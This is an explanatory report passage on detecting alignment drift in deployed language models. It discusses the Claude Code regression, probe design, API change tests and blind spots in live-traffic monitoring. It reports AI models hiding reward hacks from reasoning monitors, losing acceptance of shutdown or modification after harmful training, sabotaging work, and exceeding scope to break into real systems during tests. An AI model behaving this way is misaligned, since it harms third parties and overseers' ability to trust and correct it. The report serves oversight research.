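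Claw Times reports that, by Laurenzo's count, the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. She also had a script that caught Claude stopping too early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission. It had never triggered before March 8, and then triggered about ten times a day for the rest of the month. Laurenzo linked these changes to shallower reasoning, and estimated that reasoning depth had already dropped by about 67% in late February.

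Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that Anthropic had started to hide the model's reasoning from the display, and that transcripts stored on a user's computer then lacked it too. An analysis of those transcripts would find less reasoning even if the model reasoned as much as before. But Cherny also named two changes that did affect reasoning. On February 9, Opus 4.6 began deciding for itself how long to think, a feature called adaptive thinking, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default effort.

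The postmortem confirms Laurenzo's main claim that Claude Code had got worse and that reduced reasoning was part of the cause. Her script began to trigger four days after Anthropic lowered the default. Her count of code reads also holds up against Cherny's objection, because it comes from tool calls, which the display change didn't hide. However, nothing in the postmortem suggests that the model itself had regressed, and none of the three changes can explain a drop in reasoning by late February. Adaptive thinking or the missing records might explain it, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

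Anthropic was right that a setting had changed and, by its own account, that nobody had weakened the model. The postmortem doesn't cover Cherny's point about the transcripts, but it contradicts his defence of the lower default. He had called that default a "sweet spot", and Anthropic now calls it the wrong tradeoff. The bug was still active when he replied, so the model was losing its earlier reasoning in some sessions.

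The postmortem's list of causes may also be incomplete. Cherny later read five transcripts from a dissatisfied user and found that every request was set to high effort, so the lower default hadn't caused the problem. Claude hadn't reasoned at all in the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking, which the postmortem doesn't mention. Turning the feature off helped one user in the discussion, but another got similarly poor results without it.

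Those invented facts show how a quality problem can look like a change in values. A grader that counted invented facts would have rated the model less honest, when the immediate problem may have been how the system allocated reasoning.

### Swapping the weights and the software separately

If the company still has the old weights and software, it can test all four combinations of old and new. For example, it could ask each one the same factual questions, push back against correct answers, and count how often the model gives in.

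| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 10% | 12% |
| New weights | 27% | 30% |

Here the new weights account for most of the rise. If the 12% and the 27% were swapped, the new software would account for most of it. If only the new weights with the new software reached 30%, and the other three combinations stayed near 10%, the two changes would have caused the rise together, and undoing either one would reverse it.

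Software changes can also interact. Anthropic's length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", so a test of that line alone might have shown no effect. It's therefore safer to restore all the old software first, then add the changes back one at a time.

System prompts deserve particular attention when the complaint is about values. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with modified system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. It also mentions bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. With a fault like that, a single test request will usually reach an unaffected server. If each request independently has a 16% chance of going wrong, ten requests still have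 a 17% chance of missing the fault.

### Fixed probes and the GPT-4 dispute of 2023

A fixed probe is an unchanging question that the company asks the model repeatedly, so differences in the answers can't come from different users. The settings must stay the same too, and the company needs several answers to each question because a model's answers vary between attempts.

An early and much-discussed use of fixed probes shows how they can mislead. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same tasks. When asked whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many people already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and GPT-4's drop seemed to confirm it.

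But all 500 numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and the scores reversed. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it wasn't. Neither version usually checked the divisors, even when it listed them. On an even mix of primes and composites, both would have scored about 50%. The model's default answer had changed, but both versions were poor at recognising primes.

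The programming task had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test never checked whether the code was correct. More broadly, they argued that a model can have a capability without showing it in response to a particular prompt, and that further training after deployment mostly changes which capabilities the model shows. The change could still cause harm, because software that relied on the old format would have broken.

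Probes of values can go wrong in the same way. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 100 sensitive questions, and it answered 21% of them directly in March but only 5% in June. When they added a well-known trick for getting around refusals, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. The model was supposed to decline all 100 questions, so a version that refused more of everything would also have shown these apparent improvements.

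Each probe therefore needs a counterpart with the opposite correct answer. For example, a harmful request needs a similar but harmless one. If the user wrongly disputes a fact in one probe, the user must be right in its counterpart, because otherwise a model could improve its score by never admitting a mistake.

### Kaplan's calibrated probes

Kaplan built a set of probes in October 2026 and tested it as a laboratory tests a scale, by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight. The main probes test two dispositions: whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require, and whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each disposition has 30 questions in six paraphrases. A third set has 35 harmful requests. An AI classifier labels each answer as aligned or not.

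In the null test, the same model answers every question twice, to show how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed. On the self-interest questions, the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Of 40 such comparisons, 2 were significant at the 5% level, which is the number expected by chance.

The null test also helps determine the smallest drift that the probes can reliably detect:

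smallest detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual sample-size calculation. For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, which gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, the result was about 3 points. For Qwen without reasoning and Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more, it was between 6.5 and 11 points. The classifier caused only 2–16% of the variability, so more questions would improve precision much more than a better classifier.

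For the known weights, Kaplan trained copies of both models on 6,000 medical answers, replacing some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Because any further training can change behaviour, Kaplan compared these with copies trained only on the correct answers. Training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. Without this comparison, Kaplan would have wrongly attributed these drops to the harmful advice as well.

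The table shows how many percentage points the share of aligned answers on self-interest changed relative to that comparison model.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

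At 75% harmful, a tester who left Qwen's reasoning on could have reported that any drift in self-interest was probably no larger than 3 points. That would have been true only with reasoning on, because the same weights were 30 points less aligned with it off.

Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate run with 75% harmful training data, about 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5. Kaplan found that the model reasoned its way to a bad intention and then wrote a good answer in under 2% of replies. The harmful training contained no reasoning, so it may have changed mainly how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect again. Even meaningless filler in place of reasoning seemed to hide some of the drift, though this result is less certain.

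The dispositions changed at different rates. With reasoning off and half of the training answers harmful, alignment on self-interest fell by 15 points, but acceptance of being stopped or modified fell by only 3, which is within the noise. An average over many dispositions can hide a shift in one of them, as it did in Kaplan's preliminary run.

Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity, the numbers a network computes while processing a prompt. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that separates answers showing a trait, such as power-seeking, from answers that don't, and then measure how far training has moved the model along that direction. At 75% harmful, Qwen had moved 71% as far as it did at 100%. Its answers had also shifted 71% as far with reasoning off, but had barely changed with reasoning on.

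But the internal measure also responded to harmless training. Training on correct medical advice moved it about twice as far as the further shift that harmful content added, without making the model's answers on self-interest any less aligned. A company that saw this measure jump after an ordinary update could easily raise a false alarm. To interpret the jump, the company would need to compare the model with a second copy trained in the same way on harmless data.

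Another experiment helps separate the effects of training from those of context. Before each probe, Kaplan placed 100 exchanges in the conversation in which the untrained Qwen appeared to have given harmful medical advice. The model's alignment on self-interest changed by less than one point, though it left more questions unanswered. For this model, at least, bad advice in the conversation didn't have the effect that training on such advice had.

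The study covers only two small models, deliberate training and chat questions. The two graders that rated the probes found them easy to recognise as tests, although the most recognisable self-interest probes showed no more or less drift than the others. Results for the same unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers. That is as large as the smallest drift the probes could detect, so a company should run the old and new versions on the same server.

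### Detecting a change through an API

Customers and regulators usually can't inspect the weights or restore the old software, so they can only send requests and compare the answers. Some tests for this situation look for any change, and others look for a change in one chosen behaviour.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor of the first kind. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers so that similar answers lie close together, and the monitor then calculates, for each prompt:

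energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

If nothing has changed, old answers differ from new ones about as much as answers within each set differ from one another, and the measured distance between the sets is about zero. To see how large a distance chance can produce, the monitor pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two sets many times, and recalculates the distance for each split.

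In controlled trials, the monitor detected a new model version, different serving software and compressed weights at the next check. A small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, took 18 checks to detect. In real use, the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. At another host, DeepInfra, it registered a change at nearly every check in November 2025. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it provides very little information about the model's values.

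Chauvin and colleagues make this kind of test much cheaper by using prompts where two word fragments are almost tied for the model's first choice. At the lowest temperature, repeated requests can return either answer, but a tiny change to the model's weights can break the tie and make one answer disappear. If the model had a clear favourite, it would keep giving the same answer even after a small change. The method could often detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $2 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. The host's public log confirmed one of them, a switch that sent requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

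A test this sensitive is most useful when it finds no change. If the answers to tied prompts stay the same while complaints increase, new weights are probably not the cause, provided the tests and the complaining users reach the same endpoint. Claude Code customers who tested only the API would have found no fault, which would have pointed them towards the Claude Code software.

A dishonest provider could try to defeat these tests by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and compares the API's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. This works only if the tester has such a copy.

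Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test one chosen behaviour. The old and new versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic it is. The test then works like the bets described earlier for continuous monitoring, in which an imaginary dollar grows as evidence accumulates. A small neural network, trained only on earlier results, turns each score into a stake:

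new money = old money × (1 + stake for the old version's answer − stake for the new version's answer) / e^ε

The tolerance ε is the amount of change the tester will accept. Suppose the stakes are 0.2 and −0.1 for every prompt. With no tolerance, the money grows by 30% each time and passes the $20 alarm level after 12 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.1, it grows by about 18% each time and takes 19 prompts. Tests on real answers take longer because those answers are far less consistent.

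To try the method, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models to varying degrees. The test usually needed hundreds of prompts. For Llama 3, it eventually detected almost 80% of even the mildest changes, and false alarms stayed below 5% for all three models. A regulator could use the tolerance to ignore harmless fluctuations, but would need continued access to the certified version or a saved set of its answers.

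The test also gives information only about what its scoring program measures. A significant result for toxicity shows that the system's toxicity changed, but not whether a change in the weights caused this or whether the model's other behaviour changed too.

### Changed values or a changed habit

A habit is a tendency limited to a particular wording, format or type of request. If only a habit changed, retraining on that one behaviour may be enough, but a model whose values changed may misbehave in situations nobody has tested. A change in values is the better explanation when the shift appears across unrelated situations, persists after the old prompt and software are restored, and matches the results of fixed probes and, where available, internal measurements.

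A behavior can become widespread without a change in the model's values. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread well beyond the personality that had encouraged them, but they were still only a figure of speech. "Unrelated situations" therefore has to mean different kinds of decisions, not just different topics. If GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 reflected a change in values, we would expect the model to also give in to users on questions of fact, overrate their work and play down its own mistakes. These behaviors all put approval above honesty, though they share little wording.

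Experiments with narrow training are useful test cases because the researchers know what they changed. Kaplan summarises several, including one in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then gave bad answers to unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training presented it as written for an educational purpose. If the model had only picked up a habit of writing insecure code, both versions should have had much the same effect, so the broad change seems to depend on what the code was for.

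This case passes the test of unrelated situations, but the evidence is weaker than the most striking answers suggest. The evaluation had only eight questions. When Dickson repeated the training on nine open models, 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% before the training. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. A company that ran only a few dozen probes would probably miss a change of this size, so finding no misaligned answers wouldn't show that only a habit had changed.

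These experiments can't test the second criterion, because the researchers changed the weights and left the software alone. The Claude Code case can test it, and a change in the model doesn't explain the decline there, because Anthropic fixed the known problems by correcting the software. But with Kaplan's Qwen at 75% harmful, switching back to a setup with reasoning on would have made the shift disappear even though the altered weights were still in place. So the company should compare the old and new weights under several settings, including reasoning on and off, before it concludes that the software was responsible.

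Internal measurements are most convincing when they agree with the model's behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from four kinds of training data and tested it on three others. It separated harmful from harmless training almost perfectly and detected significant drift at about the point in training when the model's answers became measurably worse. The model's written reasoning is a less reliable check. When Chua and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on harmful medical advice, it often wrote harmless-sounding justifications before its misaligned answers, and an automated monitor missed them.

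Qi and colleagues found that harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, and Kaplan's models also refused less after training on correct medical advice. But they became no less aligned on self-interest. By these criteria, the training weakened a habit of refusing without changing the model's values more broadly. This is still an alignment regression, because the model now helps with requests it should decline.

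The boundary between a weakened habit of refusing and a change in values isn't sharp. Giordani argues that even the broad effects of narrow training are better understood as the loss of earlier alignment than as the learning of something new, and Kaplan adopts this view. If that is right, the two may differ mainly in how much of the earlier training has been lost.

The distinction still matters when a company tries to repair a model. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then misbehaved in six unrelated evaluations, sometimes by sabotaging work. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its answers in chat tests look aligned, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A company that fixed the behaviour users had complained about and then reran only its chat probes would have concluded that the problem was solved.

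## Failures that live traffic does not reveal

The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues retrained looked aligned in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. A company that watches live traffic can be similarly misled, because it sees only the situations its users create and analyses only part of that traffic. Even in the part it analyses, a person or program has to recognise a failure.

### One failure in ten million conversations

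Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million conversations will probably contain no case of it, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten cases daily.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that a sample of 1 million contains a case | Sample needed for a 95% chance of a case |
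|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million |

Measuring a change is even harder. To distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 million from 2 in 10 million, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the company would have to grade about 235 million conversations in each period. A grader that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 10,000 would also raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

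### Failures that neither users nor graders notice

Users and graders mostly judge the same text, so they tend to miss the same things. If a model invents a plausible legal precedent, the user may not check it, and a grader without access to case law can't. Other failures don't show up in the conversation, because the harm comes a year later or falls on somebody else.

A company can estimate how many failures it has missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For failures, the two catches are complaints and grader flags:

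estimated failures = (found by users × found by the grader) / found by both

Suppose users report 60 real failures, the grader finds 100, and 30 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 100 / 30 = 200. The lists contain 130 different failures, so about 70 are on neither list.

The estimate assumes that users and the grader find failures independently, but both probably find blatant failures more often, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out failures that neither could recognise. If the model also invented 300 precedents that nobody could check, the estimate would still be 200, but the real number would be 500.

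Deception is a particular problem because, as Williams and colleagues point out, detecting it often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning. They think this generally works today, but that future models may reason less legibly, leave out key steps or learn to obscure what they intend. Their graders also labelled only the last answer in each sampled conversation, so they could miss manipulation that builds up across twenty individually harmless answers.

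Some failures appear only across many conversations. Suppose a chatbot used to recommend two rival products equally often, and after an update it recommends one of them 55% of the time. No single answer is wrong, and nobody complains. About 1,600 answers from each period would be enough to detect the shift, but only if somebody thought to count recommendations.

### Situations that users do not create

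A model may misbehave often in a situation that rarely comes up. In summer 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the filters Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

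The model failed 21% of the time in the test, but ordinary users rarely create a similar situation. If one conversation in 100 million included one, and the model failed at the same rate, there would be one such failure in about 480 million conversations.

The share of conversations that put the model in this position can also change quickly. Suppose the company launches a tool that does so once in 10,000 conversations. Failures then rise to about 1 in 48,000 even though the model's weights haven't changed, and an analyst might blame whatever update came out that week. The same problem arose in Kaplan's experiment, where reasoning hid drift until somebody switched the reasoning off. Williams and colleagues likewise caution that their forecasts may not hold after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

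Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses the incident together with three others from that summer, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The company blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, so it knew about them, but apparently not how far the models would go in these conditions.

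### Traffic that nobody analyses

OpenAI's study left out business accounts, the API, Codex, temporary chats and employees' conversations. It also covered only the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, which reason before they answer. If drift appeared mainly in answers without reasoning, as in Kaplan's small Qwen model, that sample would miss most of it.

Many of these exclusions have good reasons, such as contracts and privacy, but the excluded traffic differs from the rest. Customers who use the API write their own system prompts and connect their own tools. Coding agents edit files and send network requests, often with nobody reading each step. When one program calls the model and another uses its answer, there may be no person to click thumbs-down.

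Suppose consumer chat makes up 60% of a company's traffic and agents working for businesses make up the rest. The model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 answers in both groups. If the rate among the agents rises to 40, the overall rate more than doubles, to 22, but a dashboard that covers only consumer chat still shows 10.

The agents with the most freedom may be those working inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates catastrophic harm as less likely from outside use than from internal use. Anthropic monitors its internal use separately, but those records aren't user traffic. Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a disclosed case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

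A company may also be wrong about what it checks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap, which worsened its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

Something similar happened when Anthropic searched its records for the break-ins. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. The company found them in August while assembling material for an outside reviewer. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which a closer examination of the original 141,000 transcripts couldn't have revealed because it wasn't among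 them.

It's therefore worth counting the conversations that never reach a grader, by product and by reason, and plotting that count next to the failure rates. Where the company can't read the traffic, a customer might agree to run the grader and return only the totals. Traffic from the company's employees is a partial substitute. OpenAI used it for its coding replays, though its engineers probably give an agent different work and permissions than a bank or a hospital would.

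### Signals that training has weakened

A signal can also disappear because the developer trained the model not to show it. For example, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

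The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

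Anyone who monitored the reasoning for those terms would have reported that cheating had fallen by more than half, even though it had probably become more common.

If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of hacks, there were roughly 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned 89 of the original 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Hacking-related terms fell much more, which suggests that even when the model mentioned a hack, it was using fewer of the words a monitor would look for.

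Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. That is decent evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But the experiment was small and isn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

This can happen with any signal, because the observed rate of a behaviour depends on both how often it occurs and how likely it is to be recorded. Training that rewards a lower observed rate can reduce either one. In Google's run, it appears to have reduced only the chance that the model mentioned a hack.

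Once a company has used a signal in training, a fall in that signal is no longer good evidence that the model's behaviour has improved. The company needs another measurement that the training didn't use, such as an inspection of the model's solutions. This applies to filter flags, graders' verdicts and complaints as much as to the model's reasoning. GPT-4o's thumbs ratings had the same weakness once OpenAI used them as a reward.

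How much a model can control what it writes in its reasoning also matters here, and its developer may not know the answer. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model. Nobody knew this when it was released, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### METR's review and Anthropic's position

If failures can stay hidden in all these ways, seeing none in live traffic is weak evidence that a model is safe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

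In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made the same best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

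Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR states that the conclusions didn't change. The review is therefore an informed opinion about the report's argument and includes no new tests of the models.

A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is low-risk whether its values are good or bad, so limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm but gives no information about values. That reassurance stops applying as models become more capable. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4's capabilities were limited. It also warned that some misaligned reasoning might not become obvious in the evaluations.

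In addition to its argument about capability, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning present across most situations. It bases this on experience with its earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It also expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

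Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

The combined strength of the four grounds depends on whether they are independent. Suppose each would wrongly look reassuring 30% of the time if a model were misaligned. If they fail independently, all four would be wrong together in less than 1% of cases. If they fail for a shared reason, such as models behaving well whenever they recognise a test, the figure could be close to 30%. Experience with earlier models presumably came in part from similar tests, so the true figure is likely somewhere in between.

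### Oversampling risky conversations

When failures are rare, the standard remedy is to sample more heavily where they are likely and then weight the results, as a company does for small segments when it records a baseline. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their replay method.

Suppose a billion conversations contain 100 failures, or 1 in 10 million. A cheap screen marks 1% of the conversations as risky, and these contain 90 of the failures. The company can afford to grade a million conversations.

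| | Conversations | Failures | Graded | Failures the company can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 million | 90 | 900,000 | 8.1 |
| Everything else | 990 million | 10 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

A uniform sample of a million conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average, so finding eight with the screen makes the search about 80 times as productive. The company graded 9% of the risky conversations, so each failure it finds there represents about 11. Eight failures therefore give an estimate of 89 among all the risky conversations, close to the true 90.

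Even if graders find no failures in a sample of 100,000 from the other 990 million conversations, those 990 million could plausibly contain up to about 30,000. A failure is unlikely to turn up in the sample, but if one does, it counts as 9,900 and dominates the estimate. The method is right on average, but any single month's result depends heavily on the screen.

People usually build a screen from past failures, so if an update makes the model fail in conversations that used to be safe, the estimate may not change at all. Williams and colleagues add that a new ability can create risks that old conversations don't bring out, however the company samples them.

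A screen works better if it looks for dangerous circumstances instead of familiar kinds of bad behaviour. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. It then had Claude review all 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. But the review relied on Claude's judgement, so it would have missed any failure that Claude couldn't recognise.

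### Tests for rare high-stakes situations

The company has to create the situations that users don't. AISI's 43 runs produced nine cases of misconduct, more than most companies could expect from years of ordinary traffic. If the runs were independent, the true rate in that exercise was probably between 11% and 35%.

A test like this measures how often a model misbehaves in a given situation but not how often that situation will arise, so it can't replace a count from live traffic. Somebody also has to think of the situation to test. AISI came across the misconduct while measuring hacking ability. Internet access was standard in its cyber tests then but no longer is. This change makes the tests safer for outsiders, but the same behaviour might not show up without a real network to act on.

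Models can also recognise tests, as GPT-5.2 did in OpenAI's study, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the related worry that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report. A new test avoids this problem at first, but the developer will want to fix whatever the test reveals, and training on similar cases makes later results less informative.

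### Keeping some signals out of training

The remedy for weakened signals is to leave some of them out of training. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why.

A company can still act on such a signal, but retraining the flagged models can leave more faulty ones than discarding them. Suppose 10 of 100 trained models have a hidden fault and a monitor flags 8 of those. If the company discards the flagged models, 92 remain, and 2 of them (about 2%) are faulty. If it trains the flagged models until the monitor stops flagging them, perhaps 4 lose the fault and 4 only stop showing it. All 100 models then pass the monitor, as the 92 did, but 6 of them are faulty.

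Discarding a large model is very expensive, so most companies would rather find the cause and repair it, as OpenAI did when it removed the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins. Repairing the cause keeps the monitor more reliable than training against its flags does. But a company that keeps adjusting its training until the flags disappear also selects, more slowly, for models whose problems the monitor misses. It therefore helps to reserve one grader and a set of cases for a final check, and never use that check to tune the model.

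A signal can also enter training by accident, as happened when Google's penalty reached the reasoning. Mowshowitz lists the exposure of reasoning to grading pressure among Anthropic's disclosures too. The record for each model version should therefore include the signals its training used, directly or by mistake, so that an analyst who sees a flag rate fall can check whether training could have lowered it. Keeping a signal out of training doesn't improve it, so a grader that could never recognise invented precedents will still miss them.
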